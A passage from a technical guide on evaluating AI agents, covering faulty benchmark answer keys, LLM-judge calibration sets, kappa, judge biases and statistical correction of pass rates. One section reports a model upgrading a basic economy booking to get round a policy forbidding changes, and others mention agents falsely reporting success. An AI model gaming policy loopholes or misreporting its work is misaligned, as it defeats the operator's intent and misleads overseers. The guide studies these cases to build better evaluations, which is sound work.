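All the judges came from one company, and the agents used models from April 2025. Newer agents may make fewer forbidden writes, and newer judges may catch a larger share of them.

### When the benchmark's check is wrong

The benchmark's check was the most accurate of the four at scoring how requests were handled, but it failed nine of the 55 correct runs. Such checks can be wrong because their designers did not foresee a solution, because the answer key is wrong, or because the simulated customer makes an error. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% critical errors.

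Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved one airline task in a way the benchmark's designers had not foreseen. In the task, a customer wants to move a basic economy booking to another day. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the correct response under the benchmark is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model first upgraded the booking to a higher cabin, which the policy allows for any passenger, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows in higher cabins. The customer got the new dates at extra cost, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

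The announcement calls this solution insightful and legitimate. The model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests in more detail, describes it as following the letter of the policy but not the spirit, since the policy was meant to prevent such changes. Similarly, the lamp shop would not consider it a better solution if its agent split a $150 refund into two of $75 to avoid asking an employee. The main fault is that the policy doesn't specify whether the indirect route is allowed. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out every route to a change, the model stopped looking for one.

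Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, fixing these loopholes and other faults in the tasks and grading:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level, and Opus 4.1 was seven points behind. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by ten points and the other two were level. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, later accepted several of Anthropic's fixes. Sierra released the benchmark's successor, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026, and it also includes corrections from an audit by Amazon.

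Faulty answer keys were common in the earlier τ-bench too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs agents on many benchmarks, lists known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to its page on the remaining 26 tasks, some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Im's write rule uses the answer key to decide whether a write is due, so a key like this would cause errors in both the rule and the benchmark's check, and the two could agree while both being wrong.

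### How a score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixes in the grading and tasks and to a less constrained agent harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the benchmark's maintainers, separates these causes. Switching from the maintainers' own harness to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, about two-thirds of the total rise, and correcting the grading and tasks raised it to 95%.

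The grading fault came from how the maintainers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each paper's code three times and calculated the range from the results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in their last decimal places. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of several valid readings. The maintainers checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

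These faults drew little attention when the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were genuine. So a team should read the failed transcripts again whenever its scores get close to the maximum.

Rereading only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, even though some passes may also be wrong. The maintainers mention that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successful, presumably because an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct in tasks it should refuse. The 95% is also hard to compare with other agents' scores, because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a hand-checked result only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code.

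### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Faults like these are widespread. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It looked for faults in each task's instructions, tests and environment description. For example, a task might tell the agent being tested to examine a project's history with a program that isn't installed.

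The audit reported major faults, defined as those that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks. Of the 3,337 tasks from 23 benchmarks for agents and tool use, 20.6% had major faults and another 20.3% had only minor ones. Faults in the environment were more common in these benchmarks than in those made up only of questions.

The auditing agent also makes mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults, and the audit found 14 of them. Of the 24 faults it reported in those tasks, 14 clearly matched one of the maintainers' fixes. On two scientific benchmarks for which experts had listed faults, 50% and 41% of its reports clearly matched a listed fault. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real faults that the experts missed, but the 20.6% is best read as the share of tasks that need a closer look.

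Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models. Part of that rise could have occurred even if the flagged tasks were merely hard. A team can use the audit on its own suite to choose, with little effort, which tasks a person should check first.

### Grading the path or the result

Cases like these support Anthropic's advice to grade the result and not the path. However, in their guide *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend many small tests of what an agent does along the way, because a benchmark score can fall by a few points without showing which behaviour changed. In their example, an agent asked about the weather in Mountain View, California, fails the test unless it calls the web search tool.

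The two guides disagree less than this suggests. Both accept a test that requires a particular call, and both warn against prescribing the whole sequence. Anthropic objects to requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, but its example for a coding agent requires calls that read a file, edit a file and run the tests. Mullen and Gunderman advise against fixed sequences in complex tasks, where they suggest judging the outcome, for instance with an LLM judge. They describe small behavioural tests and end-to-end benchmarks as complementary.

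Because the weather test requires a search call, it catches an agent that guesses the temperature correctly, which a check of the answer would miss. But it passes an agent that searches and ignores the result, and it fails one that gets the forecast from a dedicated weather tool.

Some steps are part of the job, like the lamp shop's identity check and approval. A test can require these before the refund and still let the agent look up the order and the policy at any point. Such tests would probably catch many violations that a database check misses. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8–17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

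*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, combines these methods. Code checks some requirements, and an LLM judge checks those that depend on meaning, such as whether the agent made a required disclosure. The judge gets a checklist for each task and must cite evidence from the record for every finding. If it finds that the agent broke any item, the run fails. These checks are more specific than the single verdict Im's judge had to give on the whole conversation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) regrades runs recorded as passes, which can expose an agent that falsely reports success.

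Each method can detect failures that the others miss:

| Failure at the lamp shop | What detects it | Why the other methods miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool expects cents, so the customer gets $1.50 instead of $150. | A check of the final database | The tool calls and the conversation look right. |
| The agent issues a valid refund before an employee approves it. | A check of the order of steps | The database ends up the same, and the final message is correct. |
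| The agent rightly refuses a refund but invents the reason. | An LLM judge with the policy | The database is unchanged, and the agent called the right tools. |
| The answer key gives a refund to a customer who doesn't qualify. | A person who compares the key with the policy | The database check treats the key as correct. |

The table omits the write rule because a full database check catches almost everything the rule would. One exception is a forbidden refund that the agent later reverses, which leaves the final balance correct. The rule is most useful when a team knows whether a refund is due but hasn't worked out every detail of the correct final database. It can then run alongside an LLM judge at almost no cost, and a person can read the runs where they disagree.

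## Calibration sets for LLM judges

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a team needs a calibration set of items whose correct verdicts it already knows. Reading only the runs where two grading methods disagree won't reveal the mistakes that both methods make. Running the judge twice is no substitute either, since Im's judge agreed with itself on 98% of runs but still missed forbidden writes.

### Building the set

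The team starts with one criterion, worded so that two people would apply it the same way. Code can check the refund amount, so the lamp shop needs a judge mainly for what the agent writes. The shop's criterion could be: "Everything the agent told the customer about the refund agrees with the policy and the tool results." A transcript is good if it meets the criterion and bad otherwise.

Most items in a calibration set should be real transcripts. Sampling them at random within groups ensures that the set includes rare kinds of request. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, sampled 100 transcripts this way, grouping them by factors including agent model, harness, task difficulty and the judge's score.

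A good agent's transcripts contain few failures, so the team adds cases with known faults. It can take a good transcript and change the correct 14-day limit in the agent's message to 30 days. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a transcript, including a wrong argument, a swapped tool, an invented tool call, a missing step and a corrupted tool result. Someone still has to read each altered transcript, because deleting an unnecessary step does no harm, and a changed amount is too easy to spot if the rest of the transcript still gives the old one. KC has not yet reported how well judges detect these faults.

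Two or three people then label every item without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's labels. They should work from the same evidence as the judge, because if they see more, a disagreement may only reflect the information the judge lacked. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images, three experts labelled 100 transcripts using the judge's prompt, the criteria for completing each task and a list of changes to the database. But the shared evidence may be incomplete. If a transcript leaves out a failed payment, the people and the judge will both pass the task, so someone should also check a few items against the database.

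The team should record how often the labellers agree before discussing their differences. A majority vote gives every item a label, but discussion may show that the criterion has two reasonable readings.

Finally, the team splits the set in two, using one part to improve the judge's prompt and holding the other back until the prompt is final. All trials of one task belong in the same part, because otherwise the held-back part contains near-copies of items the team has already studied. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the held-back results, it needs new items to test the new prompt.

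### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A confusion matrix counts the judge's verdicts on good and bad items separately. Suppose the held-back part has 100 items, 90 of them good, and this is the result:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **90 good items** | 81 | 9 |
| **10 bad items** | 2 | 8 |

Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge passes, here 81/90, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad items that it fails, here 8/10, or 80%. Some papers treat a failure as the result to be detected, which swaps the two names. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 89/100, or 89%.

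A judge that passes every item without reading it would score higher, with an accuracy of 90%. Its sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is 0%. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if two raters kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. 90% of items are labeled as passes and this judge passes 100%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the judge in the table, pₑ is 0.764 and kappa is 0.53.

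Kappa also depends on the share of good items in the set. With 50 good and 50 bad items, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of 0.70, so kappas from sets with different shares of good items are not comparable. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with that share, as long as the kinds of good and bad items stay the same. A team needs both to correct a reported pass rate for the judge's errors.

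Ten bad items are too few to measure specificity. If the judge catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%, compared with 67% to 89% if it catches 40 of 50. The need for more bad items is the main reason to add known failures, even though they make the set less like everyday use.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared accuracy with kappa for 21 judge models that had to pick the better of two answers. On average, accuracy was about 10 points higher than kappa on RewardBench, a set of such pairs, and 39 points higher on MT-Bench, another set. The MT-Bench gap probably exaggerates the effect of chance, because people could call a pair a tie, and the researchers excluded ties from accuracy but apparently not from kappa.

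A judge's ranking can change with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels reflect preferences, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where they reflect correctness. A team therefore can't choose a judge based on someone else's results.

Each criterion needs its own matrix, because an average over all criteria can hide one that the judge scores poorly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with the majority label of three annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on which files an agent read, whether it left its environment intact and whether it exhausted its resources. They agreed less on whether it followed instructions, a judgment that requires tracking every action through a long log.

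### Labels fixed by construction

A team can avoid human labelling by making items whose quality it controls. Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) did this in *SLS-BENCH*, where agents summarise computer failures from log files averaging 56,000 entries. The judge compares each summary with a reference and chooses one of five labels, from "mismatch" to "strong match".

For ten of the failures, the researchers made one summary at each of the five levels, 50 in total. The strong match was a paraphrase of the reference. They degraded this paraphrase in steps, breaking particular rules of the rubric, to make the good, partial and weak matches. The mismatch was a summary of an unrelated failure. GPT-5.2 chose the intended label for 90% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 62%. With five equally common labels, chance agreement is 20%, so the kappas are 0.88 and 0.53.

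GPT-5.2 became the main judge, but on the full benchmark it sometimes marked summaries down for harmless additions, such as extra values from the log. The 50 items had not revealed this problem. The made-up summaries were all paraphrases, damaged paraphrases or unrelated, so they probably contained few correct extra details. Changing the rubric did not help, so the researchers added Sonnet 4.6, which was more lenient about additions, as a second judge and averaged the two scores. Sonnet also missed more real faults, so the average may balance the overall score but still be wrong for individual summaries.

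Constructed labels show whether a judge detects the faults the designers thought of, and they are only as reliable as the process that makes them. A language model produced the calibration items. GPT-5.2 had written the reference summaries, so it might have recognised damaged copies more easily.

Iakovlev and colleagues also had a model reword all 90 references without changing their meaning, and the judges gave these versions an average of 0.99 out of 1. When the model changed the meaning but kept most of the words, the average fell to 0.17, so the judges were not just matching words. One person then graded 25 real summaries by five agents against the logs. The person and the judges ranked the agents in the same order, but the person gave the best agent 0.95 and the judges gave it 0.63. The person used a shorter and more lenient rubric, so the gap is hard to interpret. The ranking is therefore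 better supported than the scores, which matters to a team deciding whether its agent is good enough to release.

### People's labels on agent transcripts

Several 2026 benchmarks report high agreement between judges and people on real runs. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents against written specifications of skills, compared its judge with human labels on 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The judge disagreed with the labels on about 3.5% of decisions (kappa 0.90). Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often (3.3%).

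Small error rates add up when a run has to meet many criteria. If the judge is wrong on 3.5% of decisions and its errors are independent, it makes at least one error in 30% of runs with ten criteria.

For *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists scored the 100 transcripts, and the judge matched their scores on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Its errors tended to be lenient. Most often, it gave full marks for a partly met criterion that the psychologists had scored 1 out of 2. At the lamp shop, such a judge might pass an explanation that gives the right amount but the wrong reason. A calibration set therefore needs partly correct items as well as clear passes and failures.

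Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, break each task into "grading notes", such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 receives the transcript and one note at a time, and decides whether the agent did what the note requires. It does this several times, and the majority verdict counts. The paper highlights kappas of 0.84 and 0.92 between the judge and a person, but these apply only to agents built on GPT-5. The results for all four agent models were:

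| Agent's model | τ²-bench airline tasks | ToolSandbox phone tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Each figure is based on 27 to 42 notes from nine or ten conversations, so a few verdicts can change it a lot. Kappa also depends on how many notes the agent meets. Suppose an agent meets 36 of 40 notes, and the judge wrongly passes two of the other four. Kappa is 0.64, although 95% of the verdicts are right. If the agent had met only 20 of the 40 notes, the same two errors would give a kappa of 0.90.

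The researchers also counted every note with an "ambiguous" human label as an agreement, whatever the judge's verdict, which can only raise the agreement figures. They don't publish confusion matrices, so it is unclear whether the judge's errors were mostly wrong passes or wrong failures.

Grading notes replace a vague question about the whole conversation with specific ones, which probably explains much of the difference from Im's judge. But someone has to write the notes for each task, and a judge given only the transcript cannot check whether the database changed.

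### Six rounds of tuning a judge

In *SLS-BENCH*, a new rubric did not cure the judge's strictness. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a longer attempt to improve a judge through its prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
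| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code that leaks memory | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric didn't help, but having the judge give its reasons before the score did. This is plausible because a model that writes the score first can only justify it afterwards. But from round 5 to round 6, the number of matches rose by five out of 54 directories. Even if the new prompt lost none of the earlier matches, that gain would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Average error also fell, which supports Wahi's conclusion, and asking for reasons first takes little effort, so it is worth trying.

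The most important part of a calibration set is the part held back from tuning. Wahi's judge matched 80% of the ratings in the subset used for tuning, but 51.9% of all 54 ratings. Wahi gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and ten in another. If the subset is part of the 54, the judge matched 41% or 45% of the rest, depending on which size is correct.

Overfitting may not fully explain the gap. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 directories, and according to the paper, a model that Wahi's team had tuned on those ratings rated the other 39. The 80% therefore measures agreement with people, while the lower figure mostly measures agreement with another model. People would have to rate some of those 39 directories to separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of changing raters.

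In an earlier prototype, a broken judge appeared to improve. An automatic optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores. The evaluation harness recorded each missing score as a 3, which cut the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser kept the broken prompt. A harness should report unreadable verdicts separately. The team should also compare its judge with one that gives the same answer every time.

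### Correcting a judge's scores

If a judge is always too strict by the same amount, a team may be able to correct its scores instead of its prompt. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, examined this with 242 conversations between customers and voice agents, about half in retail and half in telecom. Three trained annotators and two judge models applied the same rubric. The table shows one annotator's average scores, which the researchers used as the baseline, and those of GPT-5:

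| Metric | Telecom: person | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: person | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Asking for necessary confirmations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Goal achieved after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

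The scores differ most on safety, especially in telecom, where the other two annotators also gave much higher scores than the judges. Singh and colleagues suggest that the rubric is unclear about cases such as a locked SIM card, where handing the customer to a person is the safe choice. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. The paper describes people as stricter on safety, although they gave the agents higher safety scores than the judges did.

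The correction that Singh and colleagues consider has the form

corrected score = α × judge's score + β

with separate values of α and β for each metric. They think it could work in retail, where the correlation between human and judge scores is 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but probably not in telecom, where it is 0.30 and 0.59.

These correlations are weak evidence for the correction because they are computed across ten metrics, not across conversations. They show that metrics with high human scores tend to get high judge scores, but not that the judge gives safer conversations higher safety scores. One metric also has an outsized effect because it counts turns, while most of the others lie between 0 and 1. Without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. Some of the annotators' recall scores are above 1, which should be impossible for a share and suggests a calculation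 error.

A correction that fits the averages may still be useless for single runs. If a judge gives every telecom conversation a safety score of 0.19, adding 0.80 produces the right average but does not identify the one conversation where the agent did something dangerous. For safety, it is better to clarify the rubric and have people read the transcripts.

### Position, length and style

A judge's bias can favour some agents over others. A judge with position bias tends to favour the answer in a particular place when it compares two. In Norman and colleagues' tests, this bias ranged from almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a strong effect in Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen's verdicts were highly repeatable. Evaluators usually test for it by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. An average can hide how often it does. When KC tested a small Qwen model on English answers,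 putting the better answer first raised its chance of winning by only seven percentage points, but the swap changed the verdict on 37% of pairs. Position bias cannot arise when a judge grades one transcript on its own.

Evidence that judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer had extra text added. It measured a preference for the longer answer of +0.44 in Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 in Claude Sonnet 4. Both studies included all three models, so their results probably differ because of the test items. A team can test for the bias by adding repeated, harmless steps to transcripts in its calibration set. The verdict should stay the same unless the criterion concerns efficiency.

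Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read both images and text, found that they tended to score their own answers higher, but *Judging the Judges* found no consistent preference for a judge's own model family. In Chong and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 agreed least with people when it graded agents built on GPT-4.1. This could be due to the same bias or to chance, since the samples were small. A separate confusion matrix for each agent model would show whether the judge wrongly passes a larger share of failures by its own model than by other models.

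### When a calibration goes out of date

The meaning of a label can change while people are labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but reading outputs changes their view of what the criteria should be. Im and a colleague, for example, changed their rule for policy compliance after their first round of labels, then relabelled the runs. A team can plan for this by treating the first 20 or so items as practice. Once the labellers have agreed on the wording of the criteria, they label the whole set, including those 20. Repeating a few early items at the end shows whether their standards have moved since.

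Changing the judge model can change the scores, even if the prompt stays the same. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) had five models rate how well coding agents judged when to stop. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating ranged from 2.63 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 3.65 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that switched between these two judges could see its score move by about one point without changing its agent. Teams should therefore record the exact judge model and prompt with every score, and rerun the calibration set when either changes.

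A changed agent is harder to deal with because the existing calibration items may not contain its mistakes. Suppose the lamp shop's old agent misquoted the policy, and its new one quotes the policy correctly but applies it to the wrong order. A set full of misquotations doesn't test whether the judge catches the new mistake. After each major change, people should label a few dozen new transcripts and add them to the set. These should include some that the judge passed, because labeling only the ones it failed won't reveal the mistakes it missed.

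### Scales, separate calls and "unknown"

The rating scale affects how closely a judge matches people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one side consistently scores higher. Agreement was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

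The 0–5 scale did only slightly better than 0–100, and the best scale varied by task. The 0–100 scale was best for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 was best for open-ended answers. The study used short text tasks, not agent transcripts, and did not test pass or fail verdicts. It gives stronger evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable, because some models rated the same open-ended answers quite differently when the scale changed. For most agent criteria, pass or fail verdicts are practical because they let you calculate sensitivity and specificity directly.

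It is less clear whether each criterion needs its own call to the judge. Chong and colleagues found that separate calls can work well but did not compare them with a single call. Anthropic's advice conflicts with its experience with its research system, so a team should try both approaches on the tuning part of its set. Separate calls cost more, but they prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next.

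Like Anthropic's guide, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, but it does not measure the benefit. The option also makes accuracy easier to misread. Suppose a judge answers "Unknown" on 20 of 100 items and is right on 76 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 95% on the items it decided, but it decided only 76% of the whole set correctly. The team should report both figures and have a person grade the 20 "Unknown" items. The set should also include items where "Unknown" is the right answer, such as a transcript that ends before the refund tool returns a result.

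### How far to trust a judge's stated confidence

A judge can also state how confident it is in each verdict. The binned measure that Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents works here too. It is called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

A judge's calibration error is computed by grouping its N verdicts into bins by stated confidence and summing (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b| over the bins. Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, a_b is the share of them that are right, and c_b is their average confidence. Suppose a judge states 95% confidence on 60 verdicts, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 60% confidence on 40 verdicts, of which 26 (65%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

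Even when this error is low, the judge's confidence helps only if it separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so that people can check those most likely to be wrong. In this example, a person who rereads the 40 low-confidence verdicts finds 14 of the judge's 23 mistakes. The other nine are among the verdicts with 95% confidence.

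## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A team can use a calibration set to estimate its judge's sensitivity and specificity, then use those estimates to convert the share of runs the judge passed into an estimate of the share that were actually good. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that teams should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report, rather than just list the two figures side by side.

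### The correction formula

The runs that a judge passes are a mixture of good runs that it passes correctly and bad runs that it passes by mistake. If θ is the true share of good runs, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the lamp shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 66% of the agent's runs. The true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 60%. If 60 of 100 runs are good, the judge passes 54 of those and 12 of the 40 bad ones, which matches the 66% pass rate.

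Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator, Youden's index (J), is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. When J is 0, no correction is possible, because the judge would pass the same share of runs whatever the true pass rate.

The judge also multiplies true differences between agents by J. If a new agent's true rate is 65%, this judge passes 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 69% of its runs, so a true gain of 5 points appears as 3. Random variation in the pass rates hardly shrinks, so detecting that gain takes about 2.6 times as many runs as it would with a perfect judge.

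Whether a judge overstates or understates an agent's pass rate depends on the agent's true pass rate. This judge overstates rates below 75% and understates rates above it. For example, it gives an agent that succeeds 90% of the time a pass rate of 84%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge's specificity was 96.8%, so it would call 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar. Any observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the study replaced with zero.

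### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate over n judged runs, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad items, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good items. If the lamp shop has 500 judged runs and a calibration set of 50 good and 50 bad items, the three terms in the brackets are:

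| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 judged runs | 0.66 × 0.34 / 500 = 0.00045 | 25% |
| 50 bad items | 0.4² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 50 = 0.00067 | 38% |
| 50 good items | 0.6² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 50 = 0.00065 | 37% |

Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0049, so the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If the shop ignored the judge's errors, it would report 66% with an interval from 62% to 70%. That interval looks far more precise, but it excludes the true rate of 60%.

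Three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so more labels help more than more runs:

| Judged runs | Calibration items, half of them good | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.070 | ±14 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.062 | ±12 points |
| 500 | 200 | 0.055 | ±11 points |
| 500 | 400 | 0.047 | ±9 points |
| 5,000 | 400 | 0.032 | ±6 points |

These figures assume the runs are independent. If the 500 runs are ten trials of each of 50 tasks, the interval is too narrow. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, handles grouped data by using each group's average.

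### Simulations and the division of labels

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this example's error rates, using 1,000 judged runs and 200 calibration items. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates from 0 to 100%. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancel.

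They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the intervals for six models were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average and contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. In both tests, the judge's error rates were the same on the calibration items as on the rest, apart from chance, so neither test shows what happens when those rates differ.

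For dividing a fixed number of labels between bad and good items, Lee and colleagues recommend

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

For the lamp shop, the rule gives 47 bad items and 53 good ones, so an even split is fine. If the agent's true rate were 90%, the rule would give 25 bad and 75 good, and the calibration set's contribution to the variance would be 30% lower than with an even split. Good items matter more at that rate because the judge's sensitivity affects nine runs in ten. The rule requires rough values for both error rates, which Lee and colleagues get from a pilot of about ten items of each kind.

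In this example, the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and having people grade 100 randomly chosen runs. The standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or ±10 points instead of ±14. Lee and colleagues calculate that even with unlimited judged runs, a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat human grading alone only if both are above 85%. At 90%, it does better only for agents with true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

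The correction is useful mainly because a team can label one calibration set and use it for many agents. A team that can label runs from each new agent has better options.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge scores with a few human labels from the same agent. People grade a random sample of n runs, which the judge also grades. The judge alone grades N others. The estimate is

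true rate ≈ (judge's average on the N runs) + (average of human label − judge's verdict on the n runs)

Suppose the judge passes 66% of 500 runs. On another 100 runs, which people also labelled, the judge passes 67 and people pass 61. The judge's pass rate on the labelled runs is 6 percentage points too high, so subtracting 6 points from 66% gives a corrected estimate of 60%. This method doesn't require calculating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

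A tuned version adds a weight λ, which determines how much the judge counts:

true rate ≈ (human average on the n runs) + λ × (judge's average on the N runs − judge's average on the n runs)

With λ = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0, it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In this example it is 0.53. The methods compare as follows, given 100 labels on randomly chosen runs and another 500 judged runs:

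| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 0.071 |
| Human labels alone | 0.049 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.047 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.040 |

The correction formula does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It makes no direct use of the fact that people passed 61 of this agent's 100 runs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that if a judge is imperfect but better than chance, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the correction formula in large samples. They also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.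 They did not compare these with intervals based on the human labels alone. The usual formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 votes per pair, so these judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, probably added nothing.

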